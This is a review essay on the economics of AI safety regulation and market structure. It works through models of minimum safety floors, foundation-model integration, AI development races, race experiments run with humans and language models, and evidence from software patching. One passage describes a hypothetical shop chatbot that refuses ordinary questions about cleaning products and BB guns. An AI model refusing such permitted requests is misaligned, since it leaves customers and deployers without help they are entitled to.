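*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider and a single deployer under minimum safety standards, or floors. The regulator first sets a floor for the provider, the deployer or both. The provider then develops the technology to some level of performance and safety, and the deployer can raise both levels but cannot lower them. The two firms split the revenue from the product in a fixed proportion. If either firm stays out, both earn nothing.

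In their simplest example, considering only safety, each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 1, which the provider and deployer share equally. A firm that contributes x units of safety pays x². The deployer earns 0.5 for each unit it adds, so it stops at 0.25, beyond which adding more would cost it more than it brings in. The provider has the same incentives and also contributes 0.25, so final safety without regulation is 0.5.

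Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which the market already exceeds. If the provider still contributes 0.25, it earns 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875. If it contributes nothing, the deployer must reach 0.4 alone, and the provider earns 0.2 at no cost. The provider therefore stops its safety work, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

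The deployer's profit from safety falls from 0.1875 to 0.04. In this example, floors below 0.375 have no effect, and floors between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety. A floor above 0.5 raises safety, but the deployer then does all the safety work and loses money on it. Its earnings from the product's performance cover that loss up to a floor of about 0.75. Above that, it would quit rather than comply without help.

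Laufer and colleagues call this effect backfiring. They prove that some weak floor on the deployer backfires if costs are quadratic, as they are here, and if both firms would invest in performance and safety without regulation. A floor on the provider alone does not backfire.

They also test whether the firms could avoid the problem by negotiating how to split the revenue. In their simulations, the firms agree on a split after they learn the rules but before they invest. Depending on the version, the split maximises the sum of the firms' gains, the product of those gains, or the smaller gain. Some rules still backfire in all three versions.

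### Why floors on both firms can help both

Without regulation, each firm in the example bears the full cost of its safety work but receives half the revenue from it. An integrated developer would keep all the revenue, so it would do 0.5 units of safety work at each stage and reach a final safety of 1, twice what the separate firms achieve. Vertical separation reduces prevention here, whereas in Tsoy's market it mostly changes who does the safety work.

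Floors can bring the separate firms closer to the integrated result. Suppose the provider must reach 0.3 and the finished product 0.6. Each firm then contributes 0.3, earns 0.3 in revenue and pays 0.09, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.21, and the product is safer. In simulations by Laufer and colleagues, the firms' combined gain was highest with a floor of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the finished product, the same levels the integrated developer would choose.

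A simple promise by both firms to do a little extra would not hold. The deployer would gain by going back to its old level at the last step, and the provider would expect this and break the agreement first. A floor for both removes that option, so each can invest knowing the other will too. Laufer and colleagues prove that slightly higher floors on both firms help both in many cases, but not necessarily where safety and performance strongly reinforce each other. A floor may add little in a market that already rewards the two together.

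### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

In Tsoy's market, a floor on deployers never reduces investment, because a floor below their target changes nothing and a higher one makes them train up to it. Tsoy attributes the different result in Laufer and colleagues to their quadratic costs and simpler treatment of bargaining and competition. The formulas suggest two more specific reasons.

The deployers in the two cases respond differently when the provider makes its model safer. In the backfiring example, the deployer adds 0.25 however safe the model already is, so each unit of the provider's work raises final safety by one unit. Once a floor binds, the deployer makes up any shortfall, and the provider loses its reason to contribute. Tsoy's deployers make up the shortfall even without a floor. They would still train up to 60 if the provider did less, so a floor of 50 would give the provider no new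 opportunity to leave work to them.

The other reason matters when Tsoy's provider does all the training and the deployers have stopped. A floor could then tempt the provider to do less and leave the rest to them, but its fee depends on their profits after safety costs, so shifting costs onto them would reduce its own revenue. The provider in the other analysis gets a share of sales revenue, not of profit, so it loses nothing when the deployer's safety costs rise. Negotiating the revenue share doesn't solve this, because the firms agree on the split before they invest.

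Floors on the provider also work differently. In the example with five agencies, a rule that required 400 units of provider data instead of 100 would leave total safety at 60. Each agency would do 10 units less, and the industry as a whole would save money. The rule would raise total safety only if it required more than 3,600 units, because the provider's work alone would then exceed the agencies' target. In the two-firm example, by contrast, a floor of 0.3 on the provider raises final safety from 0.5 to 0.55, because the deployer still adds its 0.25. Tsoy also notes that a floor that is too strict could drive the provider out of the market.

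Neither analysis includes data on how deployers behave. Contracts may give some indication, since a provider that charges a percentage of sales is closer to the backfiring case than one whose fees rise when its model saves customers money. Checking whether deployers cut their own safety training when they get a safer model would be a more direct test. Both analyses also assume that a deployer's work never makes the model less safe. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that further training for performance can undo earlier safety training, so a deployer's version could be less safe than the model the provider supplied.

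### What a single owner could see and fix

The formulas assume that every firm knows how safe the model is and what its accidents cost. Hopkins and colleagues consider cases where firms can't tell where a failure began. In their hypothetical hospital case, a transcription error makes another company's sepsis model less reliable. The hospital can replace the sepsis model, but the replacement may use the same transcripts and fail in the same way. An integrated firm would control both models, so it could trace and repair the fault more easily.

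However, the hospital is in a weaker position with an integrated supplier, which may sell its products as a bundle, so the hospital can't drop the faulty part without giving up the rest. The supplier can blame how the hospital set up the system, and outsiders can't easily check this unless regulation requires disclosure. The supplier may also take a long time to repair a fault that affects only a few doctors with particular accents. A shared design could spread one weakness through the whole system.

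Separate ownership can make a fault easier to find. In one version of the case, a single company owns the AI models and an independent company runs the patient-record system. The records company could notice when an update to one model harms another and press the AI company to fix the problem, although it couldn't fix it itself. Hopkins and colleagues also expect independent suppliers to have more reason to adopt common standards, as mobile phone companies did.

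A provider's safety training can also be wrong for a particular deployer. Hopkins and colleagues imagine a shop whose chatbot refuses ordinary questions about cleaning products or BB guns because the provider trained the model to avoid such topics. Tsoy's formulas exclude this case because, in them, more safety data never makes the model less useful. If refusals drive customers away, the deployer has a reason to want less safety training from the provider and more of its own. A common owner of the provider and its deployers would take those lost sales into account, but it would still have to choose between one cautious model for everyone and a separate version for each business.

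This argument rests on a made-up case, with no data on how often firms find or repair such faults. It shows why an integrated developer could have a strong incentive to prevent failures and still serve injured patients badly, because lower internal repair costs do not give people outside the firm any power to demand repairs.

### Better adaptation and fewer choices

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses vertical integration directly. A developer sells access to its model to one deployer over two periods, and a rival model becomes available in the second. The deployer spends effort on adaptation, which includes further training, prompts and connections to other software. Experience with the first model reduces the effort needed to adapt again. The developer also chooses how open to be, for instance by publishing tools or the model's weights. Openness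 makes the developer's model easier to adapt, but it also helps the deployer switch to the rival.

A merger between the developer and the deployer removes the fee between them. If each unit of use brings in 5 and the fee is 2.50, a separate deployer keeps 2.50, while the merged firm keeps all 5 and so has more reason to improve the application. In the main version of the analysis, however, the merged firm must use its own model in both periods, even when the rival model would be cheaper to adapt.

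The balance depends on how much the deployer learns from experience. The following figures are calculated from the paper's formulas, using the parameters of its main illustration and a learning strength of 0.15. Integration doubles adaptation effort in the first period, from about 3.1 to 6.3, but lowers it in the second period from 14.1 to 12.1, because a separate deployer would have switched to the rival. The combined profit of the developer and deployer rises by about 6 percent, so they would want to merge, but consumers' surplus falls by about 11 percent.

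When learning is below about 0.12, integration reduces both joint profit and consumer surplus. Above about 0.18, it raises joint profit, consumer surplus and total welfare, because experience with the firm's own model is then worth more than access to the rival model. Xu and colleagues also find that letting the merged firm use the rival model for some of its operations raises welfare compared with a complete ban.

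These results apply only partly to safety. If adaptation includes safety training and users pay more for a safer product, removing the internal fee gives the deployer side a stronger reason to do that training. But Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying model fixed, so their analysis cannot show whether the provider would invest more in prevention. They also leave safety benefits out of welfare and do not model people outside the market, for whom an application better adapted to its users may be no safer.

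The loss of choice could matter more for safety than for the paper's measure of quality. A separate deployer can leave a provider whose model proves dangerous, which gives the provider a reason to prevent failures. A merged firm that must use its own model lacks this internal pressure, although it may still lose customers to other products. In the paper, the rival attracts the deployer because its model is cheap to adapt, which does not guarantee that the model is safe.

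The merged firm chooses maximum openness, since it no longer risks its deployer using the published material to switch. If that material includes the model's weights, other people can remove some of its safety training, and the welfare calculation omits the harm they might do.

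## Models of rival developers

Two companies each have a medical chatbot that is nearly ready. Each can release it now or test it for another six months, but a company that waits may lose customers to the other. If one firm owned both chatbots, a faulty product would be just as dangerous to patients, but the firm could delay one without worrying about losing customers to the other. Researchers use models of AI races to study how much that difference matters. These models concern horizontal integration, in which one developer replaces several rivals.

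Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman introduced the standard model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first advanced AI, and each chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions lower the chance of disaster but also the team's chance of finishing first. The paper is mainly about what teams know, and it shows that they can become less careful when they know more about each other's progress. Polborn (2025) points out in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that the danger in this model depends only on the winner's precautions, because the other teams stop once someone succeeds. The teams choose only between safety and speed. They cannot repair a dangerous system after release, so the prospect of repair cannot lead them to invest less in prevention.

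### Releasing early or testing first

Choi and colleagues analyse a choice close to the one between the two chatbots' release dates. Their model has two periods. A firm that releases in the first period learns from its customers whether the product is safe. If it is, the firm keeps selling it; otherwise, the firm pays its liability and withdraws the product. A firm that waits runs a beta test, a trial before public release, and then decides whether to release in the second period. The test never fails a safe product and catches an unsafe one with probability β. Firms on the market together share the profit and the liability equally, except that a firm that released a safe product first keeps a share k, more than half, when the other arrives.

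A safe product earns 1 per period for a firm with the whole market. Suppose the liability is again 3 and each product has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe. One period of sales then loses money on average, since 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so early release can be profitable only through later gains. Suppose also that the two products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. The table applies the model's formulas to two cases, weighting both periods equally.

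| | Test catches every unsafe product, first firm keeps 80% | Test catches 85%, first firm keeps 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Both release early | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| Only one releases early | 0.36 for it, 0.14 for the other | 0.185 for it, 0.315 for the other |
| Both wait and test | 0.35 each | 0.225 each |

In the left-hand case, each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does. Releasing early earns it 0.36 instead of 0.35 if its rival waits, and 0.25 instead of 0.14 if its rival also releases early. Both therefore release early and earn 0.25 each, although each would earn 0.35 if both waited. An integrated developer would wait, but the rivals expose patients to a 30 percent risk that a free and perfect test would have removed.

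With a perfect test and equally weighted periods, early release is the best choice regardless of the rival when

Pr(both safe) × (k − ½) > λL − (1 − λ),

where λ is the probability that a product is unsafe and L is the liability. The left side is the gain from being first, which matters only if both products turn out to be safe and have to share the market. The right side is the expected loss in the first period. Here the gain is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, just above the loss of 0.2.

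If the products' flaws were independent, the chance that both were safe would fall from 70 to 49 percent, and the gain would fall to about 0.15. A firm would then release early only if it expected its rival to do the same, because the two would split the first-period loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. Both firms could also wait, which would leave them better off. A race therefore becomes more likely the more alike AI systems are. A weaker first-mover advantage makes a race less likely. With identical flaws and a first-mover share of 60 percent, the gain would be only 0.07, and both firms would wait.

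### Waiting for a rival to go first

In the right-hand case, the firms instead wait too long. The test now misses 15 percent of unsafe products, and releasing first brings little advantage. Since the products share the same flaws, a firm that waits while its rival releases learns for certain whether its own product is safe, and the rival bears the risk. Each firm does best by waiting, whatever its rival does, so neither releases early. Together they earn 0.45, whereas early release would have earned them 0.50.

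That comparison depends on what the firms can share. In the joint-profit benchmark of Choi and colleagues, the firms coordinate their release dates but keep their test results private, so an unsafe product reaches the market unless both tests catch it. A real integrated developer would see both results and could hold back if either test found a problem. By the same formulas, it would earn about 0.68 by waiting and 0.50 by releasing early. In this example, the rivals release when an integrated developer would, but they lack each other's test results, which they could share without merging.

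Firms may wait too long even when their products' flaws are unrelated. If one firm releases early and its product fails, it leaves the market, and the firm that waited gets all the customers. Choi and colleagues find that as the risk of an unsafe product rises, the typical error changes from releasing too early to waiting too long. When the risk is high enough, the error disappears, because neither rivals nor a joint owner would release early.

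Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large and the periods count about equally, society does best if both firms wait. In that case, patients may benefit from a delay even if it lowers the firms' profit, but a race that lowers joint profit also hurts patients.

### When a firm cannot withdraw the product

Early release is attractive in this model partly because the firm can withdraw an unsafe product at no cost and stop all further harm. Withdrawal is a remedial safeguard that displaces caution, much as filters displaced training in the earlier worked example.

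Being able to withdraw a product makes even a single developer willing to release it at a higher risk. At a liability of 3 and with no test available, the developer would release at any risk up to 40 percent if it could withdraw the product, but only up to 25 percent if it had to pay the liability again in the second period. With a test that catches 85 percent of unsafe products, it would release immediately without testing at risks up to about 28 percent if it could withdraw the product, and up to about 15 percent if it could not.

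Losing the ability to withdraw a release can stop rivals from racing. In the left-hand case of the table, a firm that released early on its own would then expect to lose 0.54 instead of earning 0.36. If both released early, each would lose 0.20. Both would therefore wait, as an integrated developer would.

This requires the firm to pay for the continuing harm. If courts charged it 3 only once, its decision would stay the same even as patients suffered for longer. Some products cannot be recalled, such as a model whose weights the developer has published. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models to weaken first-mover advantages. That would make racing less attractive, but any published model that proved unsafe could not be recalled.

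This model comes closest of the race models to representing a choice between prevention and remedy, because its firms choose between testing a product before release and withdrawing it afterwards. But the test only reveals a flaw, and no firm can pay to make its product safer. Choi and colleagues call investment in safety an important extension for future work.

### A fixed pool of resources

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides scarce resources, such as researchers and computer chips, between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Investing in safety lowers the chance that the firm's AGI causes an existential catastrophe, but delays its arrival. The industry's total resources stay the same as the number of firms changes, so the comparison isolates the effect of dividing them among rivals. With more firms, a larger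 share goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

The example below combines these elements using its own simple formulas. Each firm's chance of reaching AGI at any moment is proportional to its spending on speed. If a firm that spends 30 percent of its resources on speed reaches AGI first, the probability of doom is 30 percent. The first firm to build AGI safely earns 1, and every firm loses 0.5 if doom occurs, whoever causes it. The firms discount the future at a tenth of the rate at which AGI would arrive if they spent all their resources on speed.

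| Number of firms | Share spent on speed (equals the risk of doom) | The same share if every firm's resources double | Expected payoff per firm before doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.7% | 13.9% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 27.9% | 26.8% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 8 | 35.9% | 36.3% | −0.08 |

Moving resources to safety delays any developer, but one with a rival may also lose the prize. The first few rivals account for most of the added risk. Going from one firm to two raises the risk by about 10 percentage points, while going from four to eight raises it by less than 3. A merger that left two or three firms would therefore miss much of the risk reduction possible with a single firm.

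The critical number of firms in the example is four. Each firm expects to gain from AGI when there are fewer firms than that and to lose when there are more, yet even then they all keep racing. In an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. With eight firms, each expects to lose 0.08, but a firm that alone stopped working on speed would expect to lose 0.14.

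Extra resources per firm lower the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the same critical number, and raise it when the number is above. They bring AGI sooner in either case. With two firms, both benefit from the shorter wait, which lets them spend a larger share of their resources on safety. With eight firms, each expects a loss, and extra resources bring that loss nearer. A firm can come out ahead only by winning, so each spends a larger share on speed. The resulting increase in risk is small here, from 35.9 to 36.3 percent. The critical number depends on what the firms stand to lose. It would be three instead of four if each firm's loss from doom equaled the value of the prize.

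In an industry with two or three firms, a limit on computing power could make each developer less careful, although it would still delay AGI. UChicago Harris reports that the researchers favour considering combinations of policies, such as limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A firm that can credibly commit to moving slowly leads its rivals to slow down too. A public developer that put safety first could have the same effect on private firms, even though it would add a competitor.

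"Safety" in this model covers anything that lowers the risk of doom, so the model treats better training and better monitoring of an AI system the same way. The firms choose between safety and speed, and the model includes no separate choice between prevention and remedy.

### Whether more rivals always make things worse

Before that joint paper, Polborn had reached a different conclusion about the effect of the number of firms in a 2025 model. Each developer in the model decides how tightly to restrict what its AI may do. Looser restrictions make its product stronger in the contest for a prize, but the least restricted product sets the risk of catastrophe for everyone. A single developer is safest, two rivals are the most reckless, and adding more rivals makes all of them more careful.

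The reason lies in the incentive to loosen restrictions slightly when everyone else keeps theirs. It is proportional to

(N − 1)π / [N(N + π)],

where N is the number of developers and π is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe. If winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would destroy, this comes to 0.024 with two developers, 0.018 with four and 0.009 with ten. In a crowded field, a slightly stronger product is unlikely to decide who wins. The claim that two is the worst number does depend on the prize, however. At π = 1 the formula gives the same value for two and three developers, and above that three is worse than two.

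Merging four firms into three would increase recklessness in this model whenever the prize is small relative to the catastrophe. It would also do little to restrain the most reckless firm. Polborn shows that all developers end up with equally loose restrictions, because a more careful one would weaken its product without making anyone safer. The firm that most wants to win determines how loose the restrictions can become.

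Gan finds instead that each laboratory races harder as laboratories are added, if the industry's total hazard at a given research effort stays the same. The two models differ in how risk depends on the number of developers. In Polborn's model, a developer that loosens restrictions faces the whole increase in risk, however many rivals it has, while in Gan's, each laboratory causes a fraction of the industry's hazard. That fraction shrinks as laboratories are added, so each ignores more of the harm it does. If each new laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, Gan finds that each laboratory may slow down as more join, but total risk still rises in the cases calculated.

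In all these models, one developer is safer than two, although in Polborn's this follows partly from an assumption. Polborn's model assumes that a stronger product is useful only for beating rivals, so a sole developer sacrifices nothing by making its product completely safe. A real monopolist would still want a more capable product to sell. Developers in Polborn's model also choose between safety and strength, with no remedy available after harm occurs.

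### How large the distortions might be

Gan models three laboratories racing through a "takeoff period", which runs from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent.

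By Gan's formula, the rule would have to cut research on new capabilities from half of each laboratory's computing power to less than a thousandth to extend the period to 69 months. The cut is so large because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even a small share soon supports a great deal of research. Halving the share would delay the end of the period only from 18 to about 22 months.

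Gan attributes the difference to the contest for commercial leadership and the hazard externality, which is each laboratory's neglect of the danger it creates for the others. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in the probability of catastrophe. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the hazard externality is removed first, and its average share over the two orders is 65 percent. These figures assume a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 percent, the contest's share is 69 percent when it is removed first and 44 percent on average.

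Gan derives these figures from an assumed pace of development, not from any measurement of how strongly AI companies compete. Gan assumes that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to research, then calculates how strong the contest between them would have to be to explain that choice. At that pace, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Discounting and the hazard externality would explain forgoing only 0.0075 of that reduction, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest. No strength of contest would explain the assumed pace if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent.

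When one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Publishing research could do more. If every laboratory immediately published its findings on new capabilities, none could get ahead, and any laboratory's research would make all of them more dangerous. In Gan's model, the laboratories would then slow to the pace of the common rule without merging. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete, and it also helps foreign rivals. The model holds safety effort fixed, so a slower pace reduces risk by giving safety research more time, without any laboratory choosing more prevention or fewer remedies.

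### When rivals slow down unaided

The laboratories in Gan's model set their research share once, but the two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

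Suppose profits grow by about 20 percent a year when both firms advance at full speed, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as AI. In the simplest version, the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety knowledge. If that risk exceeds about 10 percent a year, the two firms together do better by slowing to the pace of safety knowledge.

Rivals need a further reason to hold back, because each could profit by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms always race when the risk is low, and that permanent racing is not an equilibrium when the risk is high. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Under restraint, the leading firm stops some distance beyond what current safety knowledge covers and waits for its rival or that knowledge to catch up. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety improves faster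 and when firms are more patient, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can advance.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can keep its latest system private before deploying it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Outside monitoring of unreleased models might therefore achieve some of the slowdown that a merger would. It would not make the firms take harm to outsiders into account, since they slow down only to protect their own profits.

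In the model, safety knowledge grows at the same rate whatever the two firms do. Each firm therefore chooses only its speed and cannot invest in prevention or remedy.

### Rivals with different aims

Competition may protect users in another way if rival models have different faults. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a user who consults several AI models, none of which fully shares her aims. Each provider sets up its model's advice to serve its own aims. The user can still do almost as well as with a perfectly aligned model if some weighted mix of the providers' aims comes close to her own (that is, if her aims lie approximately within the convex hull of theirs).

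Suppose a patient consults two chatbots, each run by the maker of a rival drug. Each maker has a reason to reveal the weaknesses of the other's drug, so the patient may learn which is better. But if she would do best with no drug, both makers still want to sell her one, and no mix of their aims matches hers. Having more providers makes it more likely that some mix of their aims matches the user's, as long as the providers are different enough. In the model of Choi and colleagues, similarity between AI systems strengthens the race, and it could also leave providers with the same biases.

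This argument weakens the case for a single developer, because a user with only one adviser has no other adviser to contradict it. But it does not show that rivals invest more in prevention, because the providers' aims are fixed and none of them chooses how much to spend on safety or when to release. The result is also about protecting the person who asks the question, and has little bearing on outsiders harmed by the answer.

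### Race experiments

Domingos and Han tested a simple race with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated it with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In each round, two players each choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1, while an unsafe choice moves them forward by 1.5 and earns them more in that round. After the fifth round and each later one, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two share it if they tie.

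Only the winner then risks losing everything. The probability is the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

These rules reward a narrow lead. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safety each get 59. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, it wins and gets about 110. Even at the 90 percent maximum risk, it loses this payoff only one time in ten, so it averages about 99. If it chose unsafe development in every round, it would average about 12. A player who cares about the prize therefore has reason to take some risk, even where taking risks in every round would be ruinous.

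In the first five rounds, human participants chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no clear difference, although a theoretical model of how strategies spread had predicted that unsafe choices would fall from 98 to 2 percent. People took more risks after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. This fits the worry that one developer's haste spreads to others, but it comes from exploratory analyses, and the planned comparison was between levels of risk.

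Seven language models varied widely in how they played the two-player game. Pham and colleagues report that GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices in 17 percent of the early rounds and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in 83 percent. Each model also behaved much more uniformly than the human group. A separate check of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the game only 22 percent of the time. A model can therefore make sensible-looking moves without keeping track of the state of the race.

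Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five players with two OpenAI models. Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano took risks 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, but it took more risks when leading if its instructions described an executive with a strong appetite for risk.

Even a clear effect of group size would have been hard to interpret, because adding players also lowered each player's payoff. The players divided a fixed benefit in each round. If all of them chose safety, each earned 1 in a group of two, earned nothing in a group of four, and lost 0.2 in a group of five.

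In the experiments, players choose between safety and speed and cannot buy a remedy. One player's setback does not harm another, so the game includes the contest in Gan's model but not the shared danger. The results give some support to the idea that people respond to a rival's risk-taking.

### One developer or several

In the models, a single developer has two main advantages on safety. It has no reason to hurry to beat a rival, and it takes into account the losses that each of its projects could cause the others. It could also pool test results that rivals keep private.

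These advantages shrink if the merger covers only one country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is mainly about states, warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. If the United States and China each merged their laboratories into one, two developers would remain. In the fixed-pool example, two developers are considerably safer than eight. In Polborn's model, developers are most reckless when there are two of them, if the prize is small relative to the catastrophe. The models therefore give conflicting results for one of the most likely forms of merger.

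Even if all the world's developers merged, the merged firm would not bear the harm it caused to outsiders. In the fixed-pool example, replacing four firms with one lowers the risk of doom from 33 to 18 percent. Suppose that the world's loss from doom is 100 times the value of the prize, and that the prize is AGI's only benefit. A developer that counted this whole loss would accept a risk of only about 0.5 percent. Four rivals would choose almost the same level if each stood to lose that much. As in the earlier worked example, the risk depends far more on how much developers have at stake than on how many there are.

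A single developer also creates a single point of failure. Choi and colleagues warn that a flaw in a dominant model could disrupt finance, health care and government at the same time. Suppose two developers each serve half the market, and each model has an independent 30 percent chance of failing. The harm is 1 if one fails and 5 if both do, because users then have nothing to switch to. Expected harm is 0.87. If everyone used one model with the same 30 percent chance of failing, expected harm would be 1.5. The single developer would have to cut that chance to about 17 percent to match the rivals' expected harm.

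The comparison reverses for a catastrophe that any one model could cause by itself. If each model has a 30 percent chance of causing it, the probability of catastrophe is 30 percent with one model and 51 percent with two independent models. Having several developers therefore spreads the risk of ordinary breakdowns but raises the chance of such a catastrophe. If the models share the same flaws, it does neither, because they all fail together or not at all.

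None of these models includes the effects of concentrated power. The sole developer of a very capable AI could raise prices, decide which research went ahead, and refuse service to customers or governments with no other supplier. Outsiders would have no rival model to check its claims against, and employees who objected to its safety practices could not leave for a competitor. The forum post on a single Western AGI project treats this concentration as an objection to merging. It also affects safety, because a developer that nobody can leave or replace has less reason to fear the consequences of its own failures.

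## Evidence from software security

Software is the closest comparison with AI for the choice between prevention and repair. A vendor can spend months testing a program before release, or release it sooner and correct defects later with patches, which are small updates to the code. Writing a patch takes work, but copying it to a million customers costs almost nothing. Most of the evidence concerns horizontal integration, in which one vendor takes the place of several rivals.

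### Selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a vendor that decides when to release a program and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. The results depend on patching being a fixed cost, which the vendor pays once regardless of how many copies it sells.

In an example with made-up numbers, each customer loses 1 unit of value for every month that testing delays the program, and 16/t units from the defects that remain after t months of testing. Customers foresee both losses and pay less for a late or faulty program, so the vendor has a reason to minimise the total. Without patches, the vendor does best to test for four months, which gives a total loss of 4 + 4 = 8 per customer.

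Now suppose the vendor can hire a patching team for 4,000 that removes three-quarters of the harm from defects. With the team, the best testing time falls from four months to two, and the program has twice as many defects at release. The total loss per customer still falls from 8 to 4, so the team pays for itself if the vendor has more than 1,000 customers. Vendors with fewer customers therefore do without the team and test for four months.

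The maker of a physical good, by contrast, has to repair each item separately. A repair that saves a car's owner 4 is worthwhile if it costs 3 and wasteful if it costs 5, however many cars are sold. Arora, Caulkins and Telang find that market size doesn't affect the quality of physical goods. At comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a product with more defects than a monopolist selling physical goods, but invests more in support afterwards.

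They also find that a software monopolist releases its product later and with fewer defects than would be socially optimal. In the example, suppose the monopolist's high price limits it to 800 customers, while society would do best with 1,600 users because extra copies cost nothing to produce. A patching team isn't worth its cost for 800 customers, so the monopolist tests for four months. With 1,600 users the team would be worth its cost, and everyone would gain from a release after two months.

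The monopolist thus does too much prevention, but only because patches undo most of the harm and customers bear all of it. Suppose the defects also harmed outsiders three-quarters as much as they would harm customers without patches, and patches came too late to reduce the harm to outsiders. Four months of testing would then be best for society, even with the patching team. If outsiders suffered more than that, the monopolist would release too early.

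An earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), adds a competitor. The firm whose product customers value more always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its program has more defects at first, but it invests more in patches. Competition therefore moves work from before release to after it, as critics of AI races fear, but in this model customers can benefit from the earlier release and better support.

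### Competition and the speed of patches

Empirical studies conflict on whether competition makes vendors repair faults faster. Several vendors often share a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compares how long vendors took to release a patch when different numbers of other vendors had the same flaw, using data on many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003. Patching time depended both on how many direct rivals shared the flaw and on how many firms in other markets did.

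The effect sizes come from a 2005 workshop version by Arora, Forman and colleagues, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*. Competition brought patches forward by 52 days on average, which the researchers attribute to customers who compare vendors and penalise the slow ones. Patches came another 24 days earlier because of a "disclosure threat", in which one vendor's patch for a shared flaw reveals it to attackers, who can then use it against the customers of vendors that have not yet patched. Vendors also patched about 2.5 days sooner for every 10 percent of extra sales, which fits the theory, since a larger vendor spreads the cost of a patch over more customers.

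Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, reached a different result for web browsers, which vendors give away and finance mainly through search advertising. In Jo's model, browsers compete for a fixed number of users, and those willing to switch divide among the browsers in proportion to their security. Each of n firms then chooses the security level

s* = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ],

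where B is the share of users who never switch, a is the revenue per user and φ sets the cost of security. A monopolist chooses zero, because better security would bring it no new users. Security is highest with two firms. With four it is about 13 percent lower, and with eight about 34 percent lower, because each firm has less to gain from a small improvement in a crowded market.

Rivalry is most intense between two firms both in Jo's model and in Polborn's model of AI developers, described earlier (in Polborn's, when the prize is small relative to the catastrophe). But Polborn's developers win by loosening restrictions, while Jo's browser vendors win by adding security. Whether a duopoly is the safest or the most dangerous market therefore depends on what wins customers. In Jo's model, security investment only takes customers from rivals, so firms maximizing their joint profit would invest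 nothing in it.

To test the model, Jo collected 586 browser vulnerabilities that researchers had reported to vendors between 2007 and 2016, and measured the time from report to patch, which averaged 100 days. Patches came about five days sooner with one fewer firm in the market, after adjusting for the flaw's type and severity, the software's age, the vendor and the trend over time.

The effect may reverse for a dominant firm. In a regression for count data, for each rival that disappeared, firms with at least 40 percent of the market took about 21 percent longer to release a patch, while other firms took about 7 percent less time. An ordinary linear regression shows no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

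Public disclosure was much more strongly associated with patching speed than the number of rivals was. Patches came almost 50 days sooner when the programme that reported the flaw made it public within its usual deadline. Some of this association may be reverse causation, because these programmes also publish a flaw once the vendor has patched it.

Internet Explorer accounts for 441 of the 586 vulnerabilities in Jo's data, so the results largely reflect how one company behaved during a decade in which much else changed. The number of firms varied only between four and eight, so the data provide no test of the prediction that a monopolist would invest nothing. The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), uses data from 2009 to 2018 and reaches the same general conclusion.

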